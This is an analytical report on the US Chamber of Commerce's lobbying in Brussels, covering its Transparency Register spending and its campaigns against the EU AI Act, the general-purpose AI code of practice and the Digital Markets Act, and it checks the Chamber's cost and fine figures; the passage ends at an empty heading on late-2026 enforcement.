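# The US Chamber of Commerce in Brussels: its EU Transparency Register entry and its campaigns against the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act

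## What is the US Chamber, and what does its entry in the EU Transparency Register show?

The Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America (the US Chamber, or the Chamber) is a business federation headquartered in Washington. It is registered as a lobbyist with the European Union (EU) institutions, and since 2023 it has campaigned against parts of three EU measures on digital technology. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The code of practice, finalised in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and on which companies build other products) can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Digital Markets Act, or DMA, sets conduct rules for the largest online platforms, which the European Commission designates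 as "gatekeepers". Euronews (2025) noted that some in Washington see the DMA as an attack on US economic interests, and the Chamber has complained about EU rules to the US government as well as to the EU.

According to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce*, the Chamber dates from 1912, when President William Howard Taft asked for a group of business representatives to work with the government. One of its early causes was the creation of the Federal Trade Commission, now one of the two main US competition authorities. The Chamber's *About Us* page describes it as the world's largest business organization, with members ranging from small firms and local chambers to industry associations and global corporations. In a letter to the US trade representative, *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* (2025), it claimed to represent the interests of more than three million businesses.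 That is a looser count than membership, since it presumably includes firms that belong to its member chambers and associations.

The Chamber is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues. Impala's *Chamber of Commerce of the USA*, a summary of tax data, puts its revenue at $225.8 million for the 2024 filing year and reports that no single funder provides half or more of it. A handful of large companies could still supply most of the money. US law does not require such groups to publish their funders' names, so nobody can tell from the Chamber's tax return how much comes from the technology companies that the AI Act and the DMA affect most.

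The Chamber is separate from the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU), a Belgian non-profit association that Companyweb's *American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (ASBL)* dates to December 2003. Each files its own entry in the Transparency Register and declares its own spending. AmCham EU's *Summary Note* (2024) gives a Brussels address and the association's register number, 5265780509-97. The two bodies also cooperate. On 28 January 2025, they hosted a joint reception in Brussels for a visiting US Chamber delegation (AmCham EU, 2025). Marjorie Chorlins, the Chamber's senior vice-president for European affairs, and Malte Lohan, AmCham EU's chief executive, opened the event.

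### How the register works

The Transparency Register is a public database that the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run jointly. Its present rules come from an agreement between the three institutions that took effect in July 2021. The agreement's title contains the word "mandatory", but registration is voluntary under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*. A principle called conditionality reconciles the two by barring unregistered organisations from certain activities, such as meeting a commissioner or a member of a commissioner's private office, or speaking at a public hearing of a parliamentary committee. These restrictions have some effect on registration. *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026) counts 4,112 organisations that joined in 2025, after the Commission and Parliament tightened their rules, compared with only hundreds in most earlier years.

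The Transparency Register's rules cover organisations that aim to influence EU policy, law or decision-making, whether they are based in Washington or Brussels. Covered activities include meetings, consultation responses, campaigns, position papers and commissioned research. Advice to clients on complying with existing law is not covered, nor are submissions in a formal procedure such as a competition case. The list of covered activities includes no example of lobbying a foreign government to press the EU, so it is unclear whether some of the Chamber's work in Washington is covered.

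A registrant fills in a form with fifteen headings. It describes its goals, lists the EU proposals and policies it seeks to influence, gives the number of people who work on them (which the system converts into full-time posts) and sets out its members and affiliations. The financial information it must provide depends on whose interests it represents. The Chamber is a non-profit, but it falls under commercial interests because it represents profit-making companies. It must therefore estimate what it spends on lobbying the EU but, unlike a charity or think tank, need not name its main funders.

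The estimate is meant to be broad, covering salaries, a proportionate share of rent and office costs, campaigns and events, travel, outside consultants, and part of the fees that the organisation pays to other associations. If an association spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying, a member company should declare 60% of its membership fee as its own lobbying cost, while the association declares how it uses the same money. The EU Transparency Register deliberately accepts this double counting to avoid totals that are too low. Adding the Chamber's figure to those of its corporate members therefore gives a sum that is too high.

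According to the European Commission's *Transparency register* page, commissioners, their private offices and all Commission managers must publish information and minutes on their meetings with lobbyists, and may discuss law or policy only with registered lobbyists. The rules have applied to managers since December 2024, and Kergueno puts the number of officials now covered at more than 1,400. Meetings with commissioners, their offices and directors-general also appear automatically in the lobbying organisation's register entry within two weeks.

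The Chamber's meetings with Parliament are harder to count. Members and their assistants must publish their meetings too, but they may still meet unregistered lobbyists, and they do not always log an organisation under its official name. Kergueno, who works for Transparency International's EU office, says that office can appear under at least three different names. Only slightly more than half of members follow the good practice. Confusion is more likely than usual with the US Chamber, because an assistant who types "American Chamber" could mean either the Chamber or AmCham EU. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* reported 101 meetings with members, but that figure is for AmCham EU and cannot serve as an estimate for the Chamber.

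### What the Chamber declares

*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl and its Brussels partner, Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the most detailed published figures on the Chamber's spending. It ranks the 173 companies and trade associations that plausibly declared €1 million or more a year, using data of 11 May 2026 from LobbyFacts, the two groups' joint archive. It lists the Chamber's annual spending as €3 million, up €1.25 million from a year earlier, and AmCham EU's as €1.5 million.

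The ranking links its two figures for the Chamber to different register records. The figure for the rise links to "US Chamber of Commerce", number 329382112488-25, and the €3 million links to "Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America", number 483024821178-51. An organisation should register only once, so one record may have replaced the other, or one link may be wrong. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a guide to the archive, recommends searching for an organisation's full name as well as its acronym. The calculation below assumes that both figures belong to a single series, as LobbyControl evidently intended.

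Registrants declare their costs as a band, such as €500,000 to €599,999, and LobbyControl normally uses the lower end. The Chamber's "€3 million" therefore means that its estimated costs fell somewhere in a band starting at €3 million. Since the listed rise was €1.25 million, the previous year's band must have started at €1.75 million. The ranking does not give the upper ends, so the actual rise could have been smaller or larger. If each band were €250,000 wide, costs could have gone from just under €2 million to €3 million, a rise of about €1 million, or from €1.75 million to just under €3.25 million, a rise of about €1.5 million. If each were €500,000 wide, the rise could have been anywhere from about €0.75 million to €1.75 million.

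The bands therefore show an increase, but not its exact size. Measured from the lower ends of the bands, the increase is about 71%, compared with 7.8% for all the organisations in the ranking combined. Only four registrants had larger absolute increases: Hydrogen Europe, Amazon, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe and Samsung.

The cause of the increase is unclear. The Chamber may have hired staff or consultants, or paid for events or a campaign. It may also have begun to count costs that it previously left out, which would raise the declared figure even if its activity had not changed. Timing makes the cause harder to identify, because the figure covers the last financial year with closed accounts and each organisation updates its entry on its own date. For instance, the cost of the January 2025 reception would normally appear in the register only after the Chamber had closed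 its 2025 accounts and updated its entry.

The entry also doesn't show how much of the €3 million went on the AI Act or the DMA, because it lists the laws that an organisation tries to influence but gives one spending figure for all of them. Chorlins submitted the Chamber's response to a Commission consultation on general-purpose AI, *FINAL USCC EU GPAI COP Comments* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *DFA Public Consultation Survey USCC Responses* (2025) addresses the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. The declared costs should include work on both, along with any work on trade, tax or energy, so it would be wrong to describe the whole €3 million as spending against EU technology rules.

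LobbyControl's ranking leaves out much of what the register form requires. It does not give the Chamber's registration date, its number of lobbyists, the EU files it lists, the dates and subjects of its Commission meetings, or its spending for any year before 2025. The secondary reports do not fill these gaps. The number of lobbyists is the most important omission because it would allow a rough check on the Chamber's declared spending. LobbyControl does this check for the Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo, which declares seven full-time lobbyists and a Brussels office but spending of less than €400,000 a year. That is under €60,000 per lobbyist, including the cost of the office.

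A budget of €3 million is large by Brussels standards, but not exceptional. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, declares at least €6 million, and the German chambers of commerce declare at least €4 million. Among single companies, Amazon declares €9 million and Meta more than €10 million.

This is small compared with the Chamber's lobbying spending in the US. OpenSecrets, a US group that tracks money in politics, counted $76.4 million of declared lobbying by the Chamber in 2024, roughly twenty times the European figure. Legis1 reports $19.34 million for the first quarter of 2025 alone. The comparison is loose because the two systems define lobbying differently and the years may not match. American totals can also include affiliates. In 2018, according to a *Client Profile* of the Chamber, $30.7 million of the $94.8 million total came from its subsidiaries, nearly all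 of it from the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform. Even so, no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Because the Chamber has far more lobbying resources in the US, it has an obvious reason to take a European grievance to Washington.

### Complaints about the register

Campaigners have long argued that figures like these are unreliable. The first edition of the ranking, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025), called for a legally binding register, and the 2026 edition repeats the call. The two groups argue that without fines, the data depend on what registrants choose to supply. They suspect trade associations in particular of declaring a fraction of their real lobbying spending. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) cites FoodDrinkEurope, which declared between €200,000 and €299,999 on a turnover of €5.4 million.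 Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, took up the criticism when the new ranking appeared.

The register's secretariat can remove an organisation that breaks the code of conduct and bar it from registering again for up to two years, which would shut it out of meetings with commissioners. An organisation that reports a wrong number usually just has to correct it. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the secretariat investigated and concluded that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported, including Nestlé by €850,000, and all nine corrected their entries.

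However, of the €47.7 million in changes after the complaint, additions made up only €2.45 million; the rest consisted of reductions and of entries that left the register. This suggests that, at least among the cases the secretariat examined, exaggerated entries distorted the register's totals far more than concealed spending did. Before the 2021 agreement, AmCham EU also objected that organisations disclosed information unevenly, and it asked for clearer guidelines and a better explanation of the register so that readers would not misinterpret the figures.

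LobbyControl's 2026 report does not include the US Chamber among the suspicious cases it describes, and it contains no comment from the Chamber. Every registrant of the Chamber's kind must keep a record of the calculation behind its estimate, which could show how the Chamber arrived at its figure. The secretariat may ask about this record, but the register does not publish it.

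## What did the Chamber want changed in the AI Act and the code of practice?

The Chamber began its campaign while the AI Act was still a draft. On 21 March 2023, Marjorie Chorlins and Sean Heather, the Chamber's senior vice-president for international regulation, wrote to the five co-chairs of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which the two sides discussed technology rules. Two of the co-chairs were European commissioners, who were shaping the law, and three were members of the Biden administration, who could press the commissioners.

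In the letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked the EU to ban only specific harmful uses of AI, and objected to a proposal in Parliament for a broad ban on biometric identification by private companies. It opposed applying the Act's "high-risk" requirements, meant for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit, to all general-purpose AI, arguing that many uses are harmless. It asked the EU to avoid export bans and rules that reach beyond its borders. It also wanted regulators to test what AI systems do instead of inspecting companies' source code.

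The US government had made similar points months earlier in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), a response to a Council draft. CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence* reported that the non-paper sought a narrower definition of AI and a broader exemption for general-purpose systems.

The final Act met some of these requests. It does not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but it does put such models in a separate category with their own duties, which the Chamber had also opposed. Its ban on live biometric identification in public places covers police use, not private companies in general. The Act still binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. Regulators may see the source code of a high-risk system, but only if testing has proved insufficient and they need the code to check compliance.

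After Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, Torres and Helzer (2023), two of the Chamber's policy staff, also complained that the Act might label entire sectors as high-risk. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, had already answered a similar claim in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It pointed out that the proposal covered particular applications within sectors. In education, for example, the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not every use of AI in a school.

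On 13 September 2023, Chorlins (2023) published further comments on the Act, this time addressed to the Biden administration. The Chamber's web page for the comments does not summarize its requests, so the June article is the closest guide to its position that autumn. Later in September, about 15 other associations, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association, asked EU negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

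### The objections to the draft code

After the Act became law, debate turned to the code of practice. On 19 September 2024 the Chamber responded to the Commission's consultation on general-purpose AI, which drew nearly 430 submissions. Chorlins (2024) published the response without a summary. The Chamber's detailed objections appeared only after the independent experts drafting the code had released a first version in November, with written comments from participants due by 28 November. Heiber and Torres (2024) published the Chamber's critique on 11 December. Its main request was that US policymakers raise the matter with their European counterparts.

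Much of the critique concerned trade secrets. Heiber and Torres argued that companies would have to disclose sensitive information to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI), to firms that build products on their models, and potentially to the public. The Act itself requires most of this disclosure. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and inform firms that build on their models, and the annexes already include a model's architecture and number of parameters in the required information. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) specified which details each group could receive. Only the AI Office and national authorities could ask for the number and types of layers, the computing power used or the training process. The experts only encouraged companies to consider making the documentation public.

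The complaint was stronger for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers would have had to publish their safety frameworks and safety reports on each model. They could have withheld commercial information only if publishing it would reveal secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", so a company could not have been sure in advance what it could withhold.

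Under the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies need only provide summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information without that balancing test. This is the clearest change in the direction the Chamber wanted. The rules on technical documentation changed less. Companies must keep the documentation for at least ten years and provide it on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

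Heiber and Torres also objected that the draft set no robust security measures for the AI Office, which would hold all this material. The code contains commitments by companies, so it was the wrong place for such measures. The draft did refer to Article 78 of the Act, which requires the authorities to keep information confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. But this legal duty does not prove that the AI Office's systems are secure. Under the draft, providers would also have had to send the office their safety reports before releasing a model, even if it had not asked for them. The final code keeps this advance reporting, so the practical concern about keeping sensitive reports in one place remains.

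The Chamber had a stronger case when it said that the draft went beyond the Act. The experts wanted the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" to test the riskiest models before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for such external audits. The Act mentions outside testing in its preamble and in an annex on documentation, but only as one option. The experts asked in the draft what would make an evaluator appropriate, which supports the Chamber's complaint about "undefined third parties". But Article 55 does not specify exactly how providers must evaluate these models and reduce systemic risks, and the code exists to fill in such details. The final code keeps outside evaluation but excuses a company if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators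 and found none.

Heiber and Torres argued against lighter rules for small firms, saying that obligations should depend on an application's risk and not on the company's size. This is reasonable for safety rules, since a small company could build a dangerous model. But the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply, and the draft's explicit exemptions for them were in the copyright section. These excused small firms from safeguards against infringing output and from talks on technical standards, and would benefit American start-ups as much as European ones. The Chamber lost this point, as the final code keeps simpler compliance for small firms and extends it to somewhat larger ones.

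The last objection was that the draft diverged from the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, agreed in 2023. The experts listed that code among their sources, and Heiber and Torres did not identify any conflicting provisions. The EU draft was more detailed, and it gave a regulator a role that the G7 code does not. But closer alignment with the G7 code would not have removed independent external testing, which the Chamber called excessive in the EU draft, because the G7 code recommends it too.

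### Heather's testimony to Congress

Heather (2025) repeated all five objections, often word for word, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 21 May 2025. By then the experts had published two more drafts. Heather also repeated the 2023 complaint about applying high-risk requirements to all general-purpose AI, although the Act as passed does not do this. Heather warned of fines of up to 7% of a company's global sales, but that is the ceiling for banned practices, and the ceiling for breaches of the general-purpose AI rules is 3%.

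A stronger argument was that the code could become the standard for judging compliance even though signing is voluntary. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), who defend the code, partly agree. They wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a company that does not sign must make an extensive effort to show that its own methods are equally effective. Heather asked US policymakers to review European policies, discourage allies from copying them and be ready to push back against discrimination.

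### The call to stop the clock

On 6 June 2025, Poland was due to propose delaying the Act at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers. Helzer and Torres (2025) published an article that day strongly supporting this "stop the clock" proposal. They argued that the AI Office was not fully operational, national authorities were underdeveloped, guidance was unfinished and the code was late. They also said the Act would cost small firms too much and widen Europe's gap with the US.

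The Chamber's figures for initial costs are poorly supported. Helzer and Torres wrote that, according to the EU's own impact assessment, a small firm developing high-risk AI could face initial costs of €300,000 to €400,000, plus €29,277 a year for each system. CEPS had explained the origin of the €400,000 figure in 2021, after the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, used it. CEPS and its partners had estimated that setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. The Center had probably added the two: €330,000 + €71,400 = €401,400. That total includes a year's maintenance, so it is wrong to call it an initial cost. The Chamber's lower figure is also more than €100,000 above CEPS's lowest estimate for setting up the system.

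The €29,277 is the same study's estimate of the cost of meeting five requirements, including human oversight and documentation, for one system assumed to cost €170,000. This is about 17% of the system's cost, but CEPS said the full 17% applies only to companies that do not already meet any of the requirements.

These figures come from an outside study that supported the Commission's impact assessment, not from the assessment itself. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that, according to Commission staff, the assessment left out the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI already have them. The Commission's own estimate, published with its 2021 proposal, was that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

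The Commission's figures may be too low for a start-up with no such procedures in place, and CEPS accepted that the costs matter for small firms. The number of firms that would face these costs is also disputed. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned this assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because the Act defined high-risk systems so broadly. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, however, cites in *AI Act* the Commission's finding that most small and medium-sized firms would not be affected.

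The comparison of AI use is weaker still. Helzer and Torres compare the 13.5% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2024 with the 98% of US small businesses that use at least one "AI-enabled tool". The EU figure, from the statistical agency Eurostat, covers firms with at least ten employees that use specific technologies such as text mining or image recognition. A firm could count towards the US figure by using ordinary software with some AI built in. The article's other US figure, 40% for generative AI, is more comparable but still covers a different technology and group of firms.

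Official US statistics are very different. When the US Census Bureau asked firms in early 2024 whether they used AI to produce goods or services, about 5% said yes. The result depends heavily on how AI use is defined, and because the survey includes very small firms, it does not show that Europe was ahead. In October 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) itself endorsed the US government's view that many critical American sectors are slow to adopt AI. The Act cannot explain low European use in 2024, because its first obligations did not apply until February 2025.

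### Replies, and the complaint about access

By July, the wider campaign for a delay included letters from 46 chief executives and 33 start-up founders and investors. Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered it with a defence of the code, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. They argued that the binding duties were in the Act, which companies had been able to read since mid-2024, that only a handful of companies faced the strictest duties, and that a delay would penalise those that had prepared on time. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that took part in drafting the code. Their case is persuasive for general-purpose models, since the Commission published the final code on 10 July, hours after their article appeared, but less so for high-risk systems, for which companies still lacked technical standards.

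The Commission initially refused to delay anything. On 4 July 2025, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause.

Other critics thought that US companies already had too much influence over the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the Commission had invited model providers, including 15 US companies, to special workshops with the experts. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that civil society groups and small firms mostly had to use emojis to vote on questions in an online tool. Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part, which is hard to reconcile with the workshops. Caroli and Uuk also describe the workshops, but they found it understandable that the experts consulted the companies that would have to apply the rules. Nemitz and Oueslati also alleged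 that a few leading US companies saw late drafts that others did not. These complaints concern companies that build models, not the Chamber itself, though some of those companies may be members.

### What changed

Most of the large US developers signed the code. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and IBM among the signatories, and the Commission's list, as reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, also includes Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Google said the final version was closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first, but was still worried about trade secrets.

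The Commission then changed course on the delay. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, whose AI part Parliament approved in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) sets out the old and new dates:

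| Obligation | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
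| AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The rules for general-purpose models, the Chamber's main concern since 2023, took effect on schedule. The AI Office can now enforce them for new models, and from 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers and added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

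The Chamber got a delay for high-risk systems, but there is little evidence that its lobbying was the cause. The main reason was that technical standards were not ready, a problem Helzer and Torres did not include in their list of unfinished work. Poland had proposed a delay to ministers, and European companies had campaigned for one. The omnibus also reduces overlap with existing product laws, as Heather had wanted. However, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries the Council's announcement, traces the EU's simplification drive to reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi and to a call from EU leaders in 2024.

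The Chamber's effect on the code is equally hard to isolate. The experts narrowed the requirements for publication and outside testing after the Chamber had criticised them, but model providers had direct access to the experts, and the US government had sent the Commission its own objections.

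## Does the Digital Markets Act single out American companies, as the Chamber says?

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) binds a company only after the Commission has designated it as a gatekeeper. Under Article 3, the Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also run the same "core platform service" in at least three member states, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years in a row. The law lists ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers and cloud computing.

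A company that meets these thresholds can still argue that, exceptionally, it is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below them if a market investigation finds that it is such a gateway.

Gatekeepers have six months to comply with a long list of duties. They may not combine personal data from different services without the user's consent, or rank their own services above similar ones from other companies. They must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, let other companies' products work with their operating systems free of charge, and give rival search engines anonymised search data on fair terms. Fines can reach 10% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or 20% if the company has committed a similar breach on the same service within eight years. The Commission can also charge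 up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to obey a decision.

The Chamber argues that lawmakers drew the Digital Markets Act's thresholds to catch American companies, that the Act's duties help those companies' rivals, and that officials have too much freedom in setting fines.

### Who the thresholds catch

On 15 December 2025 the Chamber wrote to a congressional subcommittee that was about to hold a hearing on "Anti-American Antitrust". In the letter, *Comments on Foreign Antitrust and Digital Trade* (2025), the Chamber said the DMA captures US firms almost exclusively "while exempting their European competitors".

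The Chamber is partly right. The Commission designated six companies as gatekeepers in September 2023 and a seventh in May 2024. Six of the seven are American: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking Holdings, Meta and Microsoft. The other, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is Chinese. But the law applies to gatekeepers wherever they are established, and a European company that met the thresholds would also be presumed to be a gatekeeper.

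Lawmakers can choose a neutral threshold knowing which companies it will affect, so the law's neutral wording does not settle whether it singles out American companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Arbitrary & Abusive* (2025), a report on EU fines, quotes members of the European Parliament as evidence that they did. Dita Charanzová, then a vice-president of the Parliament, wrote in February 2021 that "these proposals target U.S. companies". In May 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the Parliament's work on the law, said that the EU should start with the biggest problems and not add a European gatekeeper "just to please" President Biden. In June he proposed thresholds of €10 billion in turnover and €100 billion in market value.

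This is good evidence of what Schwab wanted, although the companies he had in mind may have included China's Alibaba. It is weaker evidence about the law, which did not adopt his thresholds. Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement* reported that Parliament and Council compromised in March 2022 on €7.5 billion and €75 billion. These thresholds are lower than Schwab's, so they can cover more companies, but higher than the €6.5 billion and €65 billion the Commission first proposed.

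The DMA has an unequal effect because most of the companies it binds are American. To prove that it also treats them unequally, the Chamber would need to find a European company that met the thresholds but escaped designation, or that broke the same rule and received a lighter penalty. Its report names no such company. EU officials, as the Chamber acknowledges, reply that everyone who operates in Europe must follow its laws and that the fines do not discriminate. The choice of services covered by the DMA gives the Chamber slightly better evidence. The list leaves out music streaming, which helps Sweden's Spotify, but it also leaves out film streaming, which helps Netflix.

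The cloud cases are harder to assess. In June 2026 the Commission announced that it was prepared to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA, even though neither meets the numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Its reasons included their leading market shares, the cost of switching to another provider and the appeal of their AI tools. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, objected that Britain had examined the same two companies with fuller evidence and settled for voluntary commitments. ICLE gave November 2026 as the deadline for the Commission's final decisions. Amazon and Microsoft run the two largest cloud services in the EU, which is an obvious reason other than nationality for choosing them. Still, the Commission is using judgment where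 the thresholds would have given a clear answer, and the companies affected are again American.

### What rivals gain

In its report, the Chamber complains that the rules on data sharing and interoperability (making products work with those of other companies) give regulators something like "a seat on the company's board". In its letter to Congress, it adds that foreign governments' policies shield non-US competitors.

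The duties do give competitors something valuable. *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU ordered Google to open its Android operating system to rival AI assistants and to share search data with competitors. Gatekeepers cannot charge for interoperability, so they bear the cost of providing it. They can, however, charge a fair price for search data and take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of their systems.

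But the competitors don't have to be European. Any company that runs a search engine can request Google's data, including Microsoft for Bing, and American companies make several of the leading AI assistants. The Chamber's claim that the DMA takes something from gatekeepers is better supported than its claim that the law protects Europeans.

### What the fines report counted

Most of *Arbitrary & Abusive* is about laws other than the DMA. The Commission had issued only two fines under the DMA when the report appeared. The Chamber, with legal research by the law firm Steptoe, examined ten years of Commission decisions under EU competition law. It counted 54 decisions, all of which imposed fines: 41 against cartels (companies that secretly fix prices or divide up markets), 12 against single companies for abusing a dominant position, and one for a breach of procedure.

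The dominance cases produced €12.98 billion in fines, of which €12.42 billion, or 96%, fell on US companies. The cartel cases produced €9.56 billion. The Chamber argues that cartels should draw the larger fines, because companies know that cartels are illegal, while a dominant company often learns that it has broken the law only when the Commission tells it. It therefore wants regulators to order a change of conduct in unclear cases and keep large fines for cartels.

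The dominance total matches the cases listed in the annex, but the Chamber is wrong to write that US companies "paid" these sums, because the EU's General Court annulled two of the fines, €1.49 billion on Google and €997 million on the chipmaker Qualcomm. Without those two, the American share of dominance fines is still about 95%, but the share of all competition fines drops from 55% to about half. Google's three fines make up two-thirds of the American total, so the result depends heavily on one company.

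The cartel figures are less reliable. The Chamber writes that only one of the 41 cases involved a US company, yet its annex lists Citigroup, JP Morgan, Bank of America and Mastercard, among others. The annex also lists fines of €2.888 billion on Focus Home and €1.664 billion on ZeniMax, both video-game publishers, and €1.624 billion on Westlake and three other chemical companies. All three figures should apparently be in millions. These errors don't seem to have affected the total, because the annex adds up to about €9.8 billion once they are corrected.

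The same annex lists a €2.93 billion fine on Daimler, Volvo and other truck makers, which weakens the claim that European members of cartels avoid harsh treatment. Only one fine on a US company in the report was larger, Google's €4.34 billion. In the dominance cases, by contrast, the only two European companies were a Lithuanian railway, fined €28 million, and an Austrian recycling company, fined €6 million. The Chamber gives Google's largest fine as 4.5% of worldwide turnover but gives no percentage for the recycling company, so readers cannot tell which of the two the Commission treated more severely relative to its size.

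Its figures on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, have a similar weakness. The Chamber took the 20 largest fines up to October 2024 and found that US companies had received 16 of them, worth €4.37 billion. Since the maximum fine rises with turnover, the largest fines tend to go to the largest companies. National authorities, not the Commission, imposed these fines.

### How much freedom the Commission has

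In its report, the Chamber says that the Commission calculated its seven dominance fines on technology companies from global turnover, but an annex describes a different method for competition cases. The Commission normally takes up to 30% of the company's European sales connected to the breach, depending on the breach's gravity, and multiplies the result by the number of years the breach lasted. With relevant sales of €1 billion, a rate of 10% and a three-year breach, the basic amount would be €300 million. The maximum fine is based on worldwide turnover, and the Commission can add a surcharge when a company's total turnover is far larger than the affected sales. The Chamber says the same guidance applies to DMA fines.

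A cap on fines based on worldwide turnover does expose global companies more, as ITIF's *The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem* (2026) argues. If a company makes a quarter of its sales in Europe, a fine of 10% of its worldwide turnover equals 40% of its European turnover. The same applies to a European company with large sales in America, but no such company is a gatekeeper under the DMA.

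Heather (2025) returned to the subject on 30 September 2025, after the Commission fined Google $3.45 billion under competition law, and wrote that the power to fine has no guardrails to keep penalties in line with actual harm. But the Commission must consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach and hear the company first, and the company can go to court. By the Chamber's own count, EU courts wholly or partly annulled a third of the competition decisions it examined. Heather is right, though, that the DMA does not require the Commission to measure the harm.

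The first DMA fines were far below the maximum, which is a tenth of a company's worldwide annual sales. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, according to PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*. Apple reported worldwide sales of $391 billion for its 2024 financial year, and Meta reported $164.5 billion for 2024. At that year's average exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, those are roughly €362 billion and €152 billion, so the maximum fines would have been about €36 billion and €15 billion. The table also includes the two fines that Google received in July 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the larger at 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, which implies a maximum of about €35 billion.

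| Fine | Amount | Approximate maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, April 2025 | €500 million | €36 billion | 1.4% |
| Meta, April 2025 | €200 million | €15 billion | 1.3% |
| Google Search, July 2026 | €460 million | €35 billion | 1.3% |
| Google Play, July 2026 | €430 million | €35 billion | 1.2% |

The White House called the April 2025 fines "economic extortion", and the Chamber warned of "exorbitant" ones to come. The April fines were not exorbitant, at little more than 1% of the maximum. But before the decision, Apple could learn from the law only that its fine would be between nothing and €36 billion, so the Chamber's request for more openness about how officials reach each figure is reasonable. Its request for a clear statement that fines are optional is less useful, since the DMA already says that the Commission "may" impose them.

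The Chamber also has a point about duplication. In 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under competition law over its App Store rules for music streaming apps, and the DMA investigation covered similar restrictions. The DMA leaves competition law in force, so a gatekeeper can face cases under both.

### Enforcement in late 2026

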